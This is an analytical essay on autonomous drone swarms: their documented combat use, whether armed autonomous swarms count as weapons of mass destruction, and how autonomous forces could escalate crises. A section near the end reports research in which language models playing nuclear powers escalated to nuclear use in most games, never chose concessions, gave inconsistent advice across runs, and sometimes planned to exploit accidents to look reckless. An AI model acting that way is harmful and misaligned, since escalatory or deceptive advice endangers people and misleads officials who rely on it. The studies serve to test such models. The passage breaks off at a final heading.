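Whether a system counts as a swarm depends on the definition. A loose one could include Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago and which crews can fire in salvoes that spread themselves over several targets in order of priority. An article in War on the Rocks sets a far stricter test, which excludes any system with a central controller or leader drone, and treats true swarming as something no military has yet achieved. If coordination towards a shared aim is enough, at least Ukraine has used swarms repeatedly.

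In 2016, three US F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones, which flew across a test range in a series of formations. The newer Swarm Forge programme is closer to a usable weapon. In January 2026, the US Department of War released a video of several drones hitting targets in quick succession using Nemyx. A human operator selects the target, and the software carries out the rest of the attack. The Straits Times says this capability may already be in use in Ukraine, but does not confirm it.

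China's state-owned electronics group CETC flew 119 small drones together in a 2017 test. Defense One lists China among the countries that unveiled or tested new swarm programmes in the year before the 2021 Gaza conflict. A test flight shows little about how the Chinese army would use a swarm in war or which decisions it would leave to operators.

**Israel in Gaza.** Israel is widely credited with the first use of a swarm in combat, in May 2021. According to Defense One, a small number of drones made by Elbit Systems coordinated their searches and helped mortars and ground-based missiles hit dozens of targets. Defense One found no indication that the drones decided whom to kill. Daily Alert relays a report that the drones were used in more than 30 missions and also assessed the damage afterward.

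The evidence that these drones coordinated with one another is weaker than the label "swarm" suggests. UAS Vision, citing The Times of Israel, reports that each drone watched its own patch of land, while other aircraft or ground units attacked any source of rocket fire. Drones could watch separate areas without exchanging any information. Modern War Institute calls it a true swarm but admits that not much is known about the event, and The Straits Times says it is unclear how the drones communicated. Whether or not it was a swarm, software does not seem to have chosen the targets.

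The coloured wings on Russia's V2U drones are a simple but real form of coordination. Rostec's Supercam system can reportedly do more, with software that sets the order of attack and assigns a drone to check the damage. Sputnik, a state outlet, describes a test, not use in combat.

TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* cites an article in the Russian defence ministry's journal, which says that swarms of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 percent in February 2026. The Geran-2 is a long-range attack drone based on Iran's Shahed, and the article says software divided the drones into scouts, decoys and attackers. TASS does not explain what the percentage measures, and overloaded defences would not prove that the drones coordinated, because thirty drones on separate pre-set routes could overwhelm a battery if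 they arrived together. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, complains in *Drone Swarms* (2026) that people routinely describe large Shahed attacks as swarms.

The best-documented combat swarms are Ukrainian, and they are small. An officer told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that his unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used up to eight (quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*). Analysts saw this as the first consistent use of swarms in combat, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*.

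Larger swarms remain unproven. Swarmer has tested 25 drones at once, and Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, mentions the prospect of thousands. But the director of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre said in 2026 that swarms were still in a test phase (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026). The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy, called swarms "completely overrated". Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the networks that link the drones are hard to scale up. Russian commentators reported Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front in March 2026, but nobody has shown that those drones coordinated.

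In Pasika, a drone swarm system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, a human operator identifies the targets and orders the strikes. The drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until he gives the order.

Accounts of Swarmer's software are less consistent. In the officer's example, a scout and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted", and the drones determine when to strike and which of them drops the bombs. This could mean that the operator orders the attack after seeing the trench, or that he gives the order beforehand and the software finds the trench. According to the Straits Times, the operator finds the target with the scout. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, also says that either operators select the targets or pilots attack them manually, and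 that the technology isn't yet trustworthy enough to judge whether a target is worth attacking.

These accounts make it more likely that a person picks the target, but Fink has a commercial reason to present his product as safe, and units may use it differently. If some operators give the order before anyone has seen the trench, the same three drones are an autonomous weapon only when used this way.

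## Whether an armed autonomous swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

The swarms that Ukraine has used in combat usually have three drones, far too few to count as WMD. The claim that swarms are WMD concerns much larger ones that choose their own targets. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought the claim to a wide public. In the film, swarms of tiny drones recognise people and kill them, and their manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth could wipe out half a city. Russell argued that autonomous weapons automatically become WMD because "you can launch as many as you want".

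Kallenborn (2020) examined Russell's claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, and concluded that most swarms are not WMD but that armed, fully autonomous ones are.

### What the definitions count

The United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from August 1948, when its Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. The definition covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these. Kallenborn dates the definition to 1946, but the General Assembly's resolution of that year only called for eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction", without defining them.

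The US government has never settled on one definition. Seth Carus, a defence scholar whose survey Kallenborn draws on, found 20 in official use and sorted them into six groups. The answer for swarms depends on which one a reader picks:

| Definition of WMD | What decides | Would a large autonomous swarm with explosives count? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Technology | No |
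| The same, plus radiological weapons | Technology | No |
| The same four, plus high explosives | Technology | Yes, but so would a single bomb |
| The same four, if they kill many people or cause massive destruction | Technology and effect | No |
| Any weapon that kills many people or causes massive destruction | Effect | Yes, if it is big enough |
| Weapons of mass destruction or mass disruption, possibly including cyberattacks | Effect | Yes, perhaps even if it killed nobody |
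| United Nations, 1948 | Technology, or comparable effect | Only if it could destroy on the scale of the listed weapons |

Under the definition that includes explosives, American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, a pressure-cooker bomb. One drone with a grenade might qualify on the same basis, so this definition doesn't distinguish swarms from single drones. The definition that includes disruption is almost as broad. It could cover an incident like the one at Gatwick airport, near London, where reported drone sightings closed the airport for about 30 hours in 2018 and nobody was hurt.

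Kallenborn rejects lists of technologies because they give no reason for including one weapon and not another. He rejects definitions based purely on effect because they include things that are not weapons, such as the airliners of 11 September 2001. He also objects to the UN definition, because an assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a ricin pellet, and if a weapon need only match that to qualify, handguns are WMD. But this reads the definition too literally. It is plainly about how many people such weapons can kill, not the smallest use anyone has found for them.

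None of the seven definitions mentions whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Kallenborn adds that test by asking why governments treat WMD separately from other weapons.

### Kallenborn's argument

His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Governments set WMD apart because they do exceptional harm, because they are morally objectionable in that they cannot spare civilians, and because they kill in unusual ways, such as by disease or radiation.
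2. The harm a swarm can do grows with the number of drones and the size of their weapons. Wherever a government sets the threshold for mass casualties, a large enough swarm can cross it.
3. People could not choose targets for a truly massive swarm, so software would probably have to.
4. For the foreseeable future, software cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants.
5. An armed swarm that both moves and selects targets by itself therefore shares the first two features of WMD, and should count as one. If people choose the targets, it is no different morally from any other long-range weapon.

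For the second premise, Kallenborn imagines 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. In an article for the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, he cites Intel's light shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But the drones in these shows, like those in the Olympic display, did not coordinate with each other, so the shows prove only that thousands of drones can fly at once.

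The fourth premise concerns judgement as well as perception. Software would have to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and then decide whether the person holding it is a lawful target. An armed man may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to be attacked lawfully. Kallenborn adds that mobility makes mistakes more dangerous. A mobile weapon could follow a target into a village, whereas South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, which can select targets by itself, stays in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians to hit.

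Swarms lack the third feature of WMD because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. Kallenborn accepts this but doesn't fully explain why two of the three features are enough. He could answer that some existing WMD also lack one. He says radiological weapons cannot easily cause mass casualties, yet most official lists include them.

### Swarms compared with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

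Kallenborn also compares swarms with existing WMD in four roles, judging them by the harm they can do, the defences available, their stealth and how long they remain dangerous.

| Role | Kallenborn's view of swarms | Compared with existing WMD |
|---|---|---|
| Killing large numbers of people | Highly effective against civilians and infantry | Less lethal, but faster than biological weapons and less dependent on the weather than gas |
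| Strategic deterrence | Possible but poor | Nuclear weapons are far more reliable, because so little can stop them |
| Assassination | Usually poor, because a swarm is noisy and visible | Chemical and biological agents are much stealthier, as is a single drone |
| Keeping an enemy out of an area | Useful in some circumstances | Swarms run out of power, while fallout and some chemical agents persist without it |

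Defences account for much of the gap. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, while few civilians own even a gas mask. It is uncertain how well those systems would work against a large swarm. In one model he cites, a handful of drones overwhelmed an American destroyer, but jamming equipment that already existed would have significantly reduced the number of hits.

A swarm could be very good at killing civilians and still be a weak deterrent, because an enemy who expects to shoot down most of the drones may take the risk. The 2026 essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, however, argues that swarms would suit weaker states that want a deterrent but lack nuclear weapons, because a swarm could threaten a whole city, which gas usually can't, without spreading beyond it, as a disease might. This is compatible with Kallenborn's ranking, which puts swarms behind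 nuclear weapons. But the essay assumes that cities would remain nearly impossible to defend, and nobody has tested that assumption with a large swarm.

### Where the argument is weak

If the ability to scale up made a weapon a WMD, artillery and bombers would qualify, since they also do more harm in larger numbers, and most of the world's armies would have had WMD for a century. American bombers killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, without nuclear weapons. When the UN commission defined WMD three years later, it did not list bombers.

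Kallenborn replies that bomber crews can aim at military targets, whereas a fully autonomous swarm cannot be relied on to do so. A better reply, closer to Russell's, is that more than 3,000 airmen flew in the Tokyo raid, while a few people might launch a swarm of thousands of drones. As with chemical attacks by autonomous drones, far fewer people would have the chance to refuse, though others would still have to build, transport and maintain the drones.

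Defences make the harm less certain but don't limit it. According to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, three-quarters of the drones made today never reach their targets. At that rate an attacker would need four times as many drones as if all of them got through, which raises the cost and makes the preparations harder to hide. Existing WMD face similar problems, since troops with masks and shelter can survive gas.

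The prospect of better sensors is a stronger objection to the argument. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually distinguish targets better than soldiers do. A robot can hold its fire because it has no life to protect, and it doesn't panic. It may also see better than a person and combine more sources of information. Kallenborn replies that armies would still want to keep their robots, so they might not program them to take many more risks than soldiers do. He adds that a lack of emotion helps only if the machine's judgment is already near human level, but he accepts that technology may solve part of the problem.

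If a swarm counted as a WMD because of how it selects targets, it could stop being one after a software update, or whenever a person approved its targets. That would be odd, since a nerve agent remains a chemical weapon however carefully someone uses it.

Whether a swarm is indiscriminate also depends on where it is used. Kallenborn thinks warships are easier to distinguish than soldiers, because they are large, carry visible weapons and have little to hide behind on the open ocean. An autonomous swarm that attacked only warships in mid-ocean might harm few civilians, so his Modern War Institute article goes too far in calling such swarms "inherently" indiscriminate. He could fairly reply that a nuclear weapon used against a fleet would also kill few civilians and still be called a WMD, but that is because of its destructive power, not because it fails to discriminate.

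A swarm that distinguished accurately between people could still be used for mass murder. Kallenborn warns that a government could use one for genocide if software picked out victims by visible signs of ethnicity. How well a swarm distinguishes between people is therefore a poor test of whether it is a WMD, though it matters a great deal to whether an attack is lawful. The UN's test of comparable destructive effect works better. No known swarm meets it today, though a much larger one could.

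### Whether terrorists could use one

A group that wants to kill civilians does not need software that spares them, but it still has to get the drones to work together. In *Swarming Terror*, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) doubt that most groups could do this on a large scale.

Buying fifty drones is easy, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members, too few to pilot them all. A large organisation could train more pilots, though coordinating a dozen of them is difficult. Software could let the drones coordinate or fly themselves, but that takes more technical skill than most groups have. Affordable drones also carry only a few pounds, so a group that wants mass casualties may prefer a truck bomb like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

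The record up to 2022 largely supports them. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, and an American general said 12 of its drones had once been overhead at the same time, but they were simple commercial models and not a swarm. In January 2018, 13 crude armed drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said they had hurt nobody. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no evidence of this. The 2019 attack on the Abqaiq and Khurais oil facilities did far more damage, halting over half of Saudi Arabia's daily output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but later evidence pointed to Iran, so the attack is weak evidence of what a group can do without state support.

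Kallenborn and colleagues still take the threat seriously, because several drones can overwhelm defences built to stop one, and an attack on a head of state needs only one to get through. They also describe "mass discriminatory terrorism", in which drones use facial recognition to attack many chosen people, such as one party's members of Congress, but few others. They want governments to watch for bulk purchases of drones and for interest in software that controls many at once, and to protect the most likely targets first.

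*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that ethics and military priorities hold back drone weapons for indiscriminate attacks more than engineering does. It describes the technology as "already—or very nearly—ready." In its account, armies still need human pilots to control drones mostly because soldiers wear camouflage, set decoys and fight close to friendly troops, and an attacker willing to kill anyone avoids those problems.

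This weakens the 2022 argument about pilots, since drones that find people by themselves would not need pilots. But the essay's text doesn't fully support its title. According to the essay, navigation, sensors and weapons must still be combined in one small, cheap machine, which is much the same kind of technical work that Kallenborn and colleagues thought most groups would struggle with. Demonstrating each part separately doesn't show that thousands of finished drones would work. Such a swarm is more realistic for a government, or a group it supplies, than for a small cell working alone.

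One reader of the essay objected that anyone willing to kill indiscriminately can already use gas, bombs or sieges. The author replied that drones would make threatening a city cheap, and that sanctions can't easily block drone parts because they have ordinary civilian uses. The second point has more support, because sanctions have not kept Russia from obtaining electronics for its weapons. It is much less clear whether a swarm would be cheaper than the bombs and shells that have ruined many cities.

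### What the label would change

No treaty bans WMD in general, so calling a swarm a WMD would not by itself make it illegal to build or use one.

The label would matter most for two treaties that restrict WMD without defining them. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing WMD in orbit or on celestial bodies, and the Seabed Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons also covers other WMD. Kallenborn wants the United States to declare that both treaties cover fully autonomous swarms. This might also protect missile submarines from drones waiting on the seabed. But an American declaration wouldn't bind other members, and agreement on space weapons is already difficult. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 167 to 4 for a resolution restating the duty to keep WMD out of orbit, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Russia voted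 against it and China abstained.

Kallenborn also proposes updating Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has obliged states to keep WMD away from terrorists. The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and uncrewed systems specially designed to deliver them, so classifying swarms armed with explosives as WMD wouldn't by itself extend the resolution to them.

The UN has a procedure for considering new types of WMD. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Belarusian Resolution is adopted by the UN GA First Committee* (2017) explains that Belarus proposes a resolution against developing them every three years. The resolution uses the 1948 test of comparable destructive effect and asks the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to recommend negotiations on any new type it identifies. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 173 votes to 3 in 2017. Israel,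 Ukraine and the United States cast the only votes against in 2020, according to the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons*. The Belarusian state news agency BelTA reported that the committee approved it again in November 2026, with 177 votes in favour and Russia and China among the 20 sponsors.

Those votes do not commit any state to treating swarms as WMD. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. It works by consensus, so any member developing large swarms could block a recommendation to ban them.

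Kallenborn expects the WMD label to affect deterrence too, because governments might intervene against a state that used such a swarm on civilians. He cites a December 2012 poll in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent said they would if its government used chemical weapons against its people. The poll is weak evidence for the label's effect, because the question was about chemical weapons and Kallenborn himself uses the result to argue that the term "WMD" isn't needed to move opinion. Support given in answer to a hypothetical question may also not last. After a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, nearly six in ten Americans opposed missile strikes in response.

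A wider label could also damage the taboo on chemical weapons, which is easier to defend because the rule is simple and a laboratory can often detect a breach. Armies use drones every day, and investigators may be unable to tell from the wreckage whether software chose the target. If governments regularly accused each other of using WMD on evidence nobody could check, the accusation would lose force, and a government caught using gas could claim that its enemies were no better. Kallenborn would limit the label to swarms above some threshold of firepower. Nobody is known to have built one that large, so governments could still agree on the rule before anyone broke it, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. But a blinding laser is defined by its effect on people's eyes, while inspectors applying Kallenborn's threshold would need to know both a swarm's firepower and what its code allows.

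Classifying armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction might even make a nuclear response to them more likely. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response if an enemy uses nuclear weapons "or other types of weapons of mass destruction" against Russia or its forces abroad. If governments accepted the classification, Moscow could cite that clause after a swarm attack on its troops in Ukraine, even if the drones carried only conventional explosives.

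## How autonomous forces can escalate a crisis

Russia would have to decide to answer a swarm attack with a nuclear weapon, but autonomous forces could also draw two governments into a fight that neither chose. Leaders may take more risks when no crew is exposed, and an accident may look deliberate. The weapons on each side may also respond to each other, and do so faster than leaders can confer. A hypothetical encounter at sea shows how these four mechanisms can combine.

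Arland and Boria claim the same reef. Each has programmed its armed uncrewed boats to fire on any vessel that takes part in an attack on them.

| Time | Event | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Arland sends six armed boats to patrol the reef | Arland's prime minister |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Boria sends six boats of its own, with a crewed frigate some distance behind | Boria's president |
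| Tuesday, 14:00:00 | A steering fault drives an Arland boat into a Borian one and sinks it | Nobody |
| 14:00:05 | Borian boats fire on the boat that hit theirs | Borian software |
| 14:00:10 | Arland's boats fire back | Arland's software |
| 14:01:30 | With seven boats lost, Arland's boats identify the frigate as part of the attack and hit it with a missile, killing 12 sailors | Arland's software |
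| 14:04 | The first reports reach both capitals | Duty officers, who call their ministers |
| 14:20 | The two leaders learn of the deaths | Both leaders, who must now choose a response |

### Risks that leaders take when no crew is exposed

Arland's navy had asked for the same patrol a year earlier, using a frigate. The prime minister refused because a clash could have killed sailors and forced her to retaliate. Uncrewed boats put no sailors at risk, so she approved the patrol, and Boria's president then sent boats for the same reason. Soon twelve armed boats were circling a reef that might otherwise have had none. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the state that sends them.

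Leaders may also react less strongly when they lose a drone. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) tested this with 28 American national security professionals in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three were told it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

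All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one player suggested billing Katunia for the Predator.

Seven games are very few, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether or not the aircraft had a crew. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so the chance of randomly assigning the crewed scenario to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

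Real cases fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million in June 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump explained, "We had nobody in the drone." The World (2022) also credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. But governments can also hold back after losing people. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States mobilised forces but did not strike.

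Restraint after each loss doesn't guarantee fewer wars, because drones may also make such losses more common. Lin-Greenberg found in a separate game that players might shoot down a rival's drones more readily if they expected no retaliation. The overall danger depends on both effects:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

Drones could cause more escalations overall even if each shootdown is less likely to escalate, because more of them may be shot down. If crewed patrols led to one shootdown in ten years, with a 20 percent chance of escalation, the expected number of escalations would be 0.2. Ten drone shootdowns in the same period would lower that to 0.1 if each had a 1 percent chance of escalating, but raise it to 0.3 if each had a 3 percent chance. Lin-Greenberg's main wargames provide evidence about the chance of escalation after an incident, but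 they do not measure how many more incidents there would be.

In a later book, quoted by Seed Daily, he writes that uses of drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government can shoot down a drone when a protest seems too weak and killing a pilot too dangerous. This option gives both sides another point at which to stop escalating, but it also makes the first use of force easier.

### Accidents that look deliberate

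The collision at the reef could start a crisis even if both navies had programmed their boats to hold fire:

1. The steering fails, and Arland's boat turns and rams a Borian one.
2. Borian sensors record a turn and an impact, as they would in a deliberate attack.
3. Arland's navy may not know the cause for days, because the best evidence is in a damaged boat or on the seabed.
4. Arland calls the collision an accident, but Boria knows that a guilty government would make the same claim.
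5. Boria's leaders prepare for a second attack, since they could lose the frigate if they trusted Arland and were wrong.

A crew could have radioed a warning when the steering failed. Sailors also have a strong reason not to ram another vessel, because they might drown. An uncrewed boat has neither safeguard. Arland could also order a deliberate attack and blame the software, so its explanation would be less believable even when true.

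This danger will probably grow in the Pacific, where China and the United States both plan to deploy large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that a tabletop game run by two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution, led to a call for rules to prevent collisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study by Lamparth and colleagues, used a game with 107 national security experts in which an autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties during a fictional US-China crisis.

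### Systems that provoke each other

After the collision, the software on each side's boats classifies the other side's defensive fire as a new attack. Borian boats fire, Arland's boats detect the shots and fire back, the Borian boats fire again in response, and the cycle repeats.

This can happen even if neither navy programs its boats to overreact. Suppose each side returns nine shots for every ten it detects. If Boria fires ten shots, Arland returns nine and Boria then fires about eight, so the exchange dies away. But suppose that smoke and spray cause both sides' sensors to count twelve shots for every ten fired. Each side then returns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 shots for every shot the other really fires, and the exchange grows. In general, it grows when

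a × b > 1

where a and b are the number of shots each side returns for each shot the other fires.

If each side replies once every ten seconds, they complete eight rounds in 80 seconds. Over that time, the rate of fire would fall by about four-fifths with accurate sensors but more than triple with the miscounting. A small error therefore determines whether the clash ends by itself or reaches the frigate.

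Neither navy could easily have found this problem in testing. Arland can test its boats only against a guess at how Borian boats behave, because Boria keeps its software secret and may have changed it the week before, so the two systems interact for the first time during the crisis.

### Machines that act faster than leaders can confer

The shooting at the reef lasts 85 seconds. The first reports reach the capitals two and a half minutes after the missile hits the frigate, and the leaders do not hear of the deaths until 14:20. They could have stopped the exchange if each round had taken an hour. Now they have to decide how to respond to the deaths of 12 sailors and a missile launch that none of them ordered.

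The navies gave their software this authority because they could lose the boats while waiting for permission. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) describes faster reactions as a powerful advantage and reports that some Chinese military academics expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions. Some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". CNAS (2021) adds that governments might then struggle to end a war as well as control it. The two leaders could agree to a ceasefire at 14:30, but it would fail if jamming kept the order from reaching their remaining boats.

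Speed is dangerous when the two sides' systems provoke each other, because leaders cannot interrupt the exchange. It would do little harm if each system fired once and then stopped. Arland could have kept the speed and reduced the danger by forbidding its boats to attack crewed ships without approval. But a commander might resist such a rule because Boria could then have directed its own boats safely from the frigate.

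### The comparison with the 2010 stock market crash

Paul Scharre, now at CNAS, calls this kind of conflict a "flash war", after the flash crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. A large automated sale in a falling market set off rapid trading among other firms' algorithms. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points during the day, much of that within minutes, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre asks whether military systems could interact "so fast that they escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control".

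Comparing autonomous forces to trading algorithms works well for mutual provocation and speed. The trading firms had not planned a crash together, but their algorithms caused one by reacting to each other before people could step in. Two navies could have the same problem even if each navy's software seemed sensible in its own tests.

Unlike a financial market, a battle has no authority that can stop both sides at once. An automatic five-second pause in a futures market helped to halt the 2010 market fall, and the exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers", which suspend trading in a stock whose price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests them as a model for military AI. But if Arland's boats pause alone, Boria's can go on firing at them. A joint pause would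 need an agreement made in advance, and no one can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading algorithms can place thousands of orders in a second, while boats need time to move and eventually run out of ammunition. Commanders can also limit how many autonomous weapons they send and where these may go. Cyber operations are closer to financial trading because software can attack and respond without moving anything. No publicly known war has begun this way, so the comparison shows a possible mechanism but not how likely it is.

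### RAND's game of machines and deterrence

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2020) presents a war game set in a future where China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan, and both sides had many autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese non-profit, describes the moves.

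In a wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to operate fully autonomously. China only watched at first. Then, on the advice of its AI, it sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China tried to keep Japanese ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was sunk. China then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China declared victory, but the American players said they would have considered attacking its aircraft carriers next.

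No decisive move in this account clearly depended on speed. The crisis escalated more because a machine gave one side advice that the other could not understand, and because China treated attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk. The American and Japanese players responded to those attacks by killing a crew. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found after the loss of a single drone may therefore not last through a series of losses, and he too expects repeated attacks to weaken it.

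RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can reconsider and the loss of a machine is easier to accept. It judged escalation most likely when machines decide and people are exposed to attack, as with the frigate at the reef, where software chose the target and sailors died.

The American and Japanese players mostly kept people in charge and put machines at risk. This arrangement was safer, but it left China to determine when the conflict escalated. A government that saw this result might decide to delegate more to machines. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This signal is weak because a rival may not notice the change or believe it, and a claim to have automated a nuclear launch has a similar weakness.

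### War games played by language models

Researchers have also had large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders in games. These games matter because military staffs are starting to use such models for analysis and advice. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, raises the possibility that planners will rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

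In an influential early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

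In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intention and separately chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

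GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The games also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one and only that player knew. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two followed accidents that escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Some models also planned to exploit their own accidents, for example by letting the opponent keep thinking they were reckless.

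A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on four areas of nuclear policy. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model advised a state on which of five actions to take, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to these scenarios, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

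The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If there were an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use at every decision, about 47 percent of the games would include it:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47

Repetition could therefore explain much of the difference, but not all of it. The rest could come from the models escalating in response to each other, the deadlines or the choice of models. Payne's rules may also have contributed, since every game had a winner and a concession could mean losing ground.

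Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. They put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and the five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others, which an official who asked only once would not know. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though this may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

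### What war games can show about governments

A war game can reveal a path to war that planners had not considered. Running several games that differ in only one detail can also show whether that detail affects the players. Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that players who face consequences within a game behave more realistically than people answering a survey. Lin-Greenberg's games are good evidence by that standard. RAND's game had no comparison group, so it can suggest that autonomy caused the escalation but cannot show that the crisis would have gone better without it.

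These games cannot show how often real governments would escalate. Players know that nobody will die, and according to War on the Rocks, games give them a strong bias towards action. Leaders in a real crisis can wait, consult allies or ignore an incident for a week, as Russia did after Turkey shot down its drone. Lin-Greenberg's teams were planning for a military commander, and a president might weigh public opinion more heavily. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing combat games to answer questions about deterrence, because political questions require different information.

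Games played by language models are even weaker evidence about governments. Running one model a thousand times is more like questioning one unusual person a thousand times than observing a thousand cabinets. The models have also learned from books about nuclear strategy, so Payne's finding that they reason much like Thomas Schelling may only mean that their training data included Schelling's ideas. Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

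These studies are more useful as tests of the models. A defence ministry that plans to use a model as an adviser has good reason to care that the model's advice changes between runs or under a deadline. The ministry would still need to test its own system with its own officials, who might reject bad advice or trust it too readily.

### How autonomy could calm a crisis

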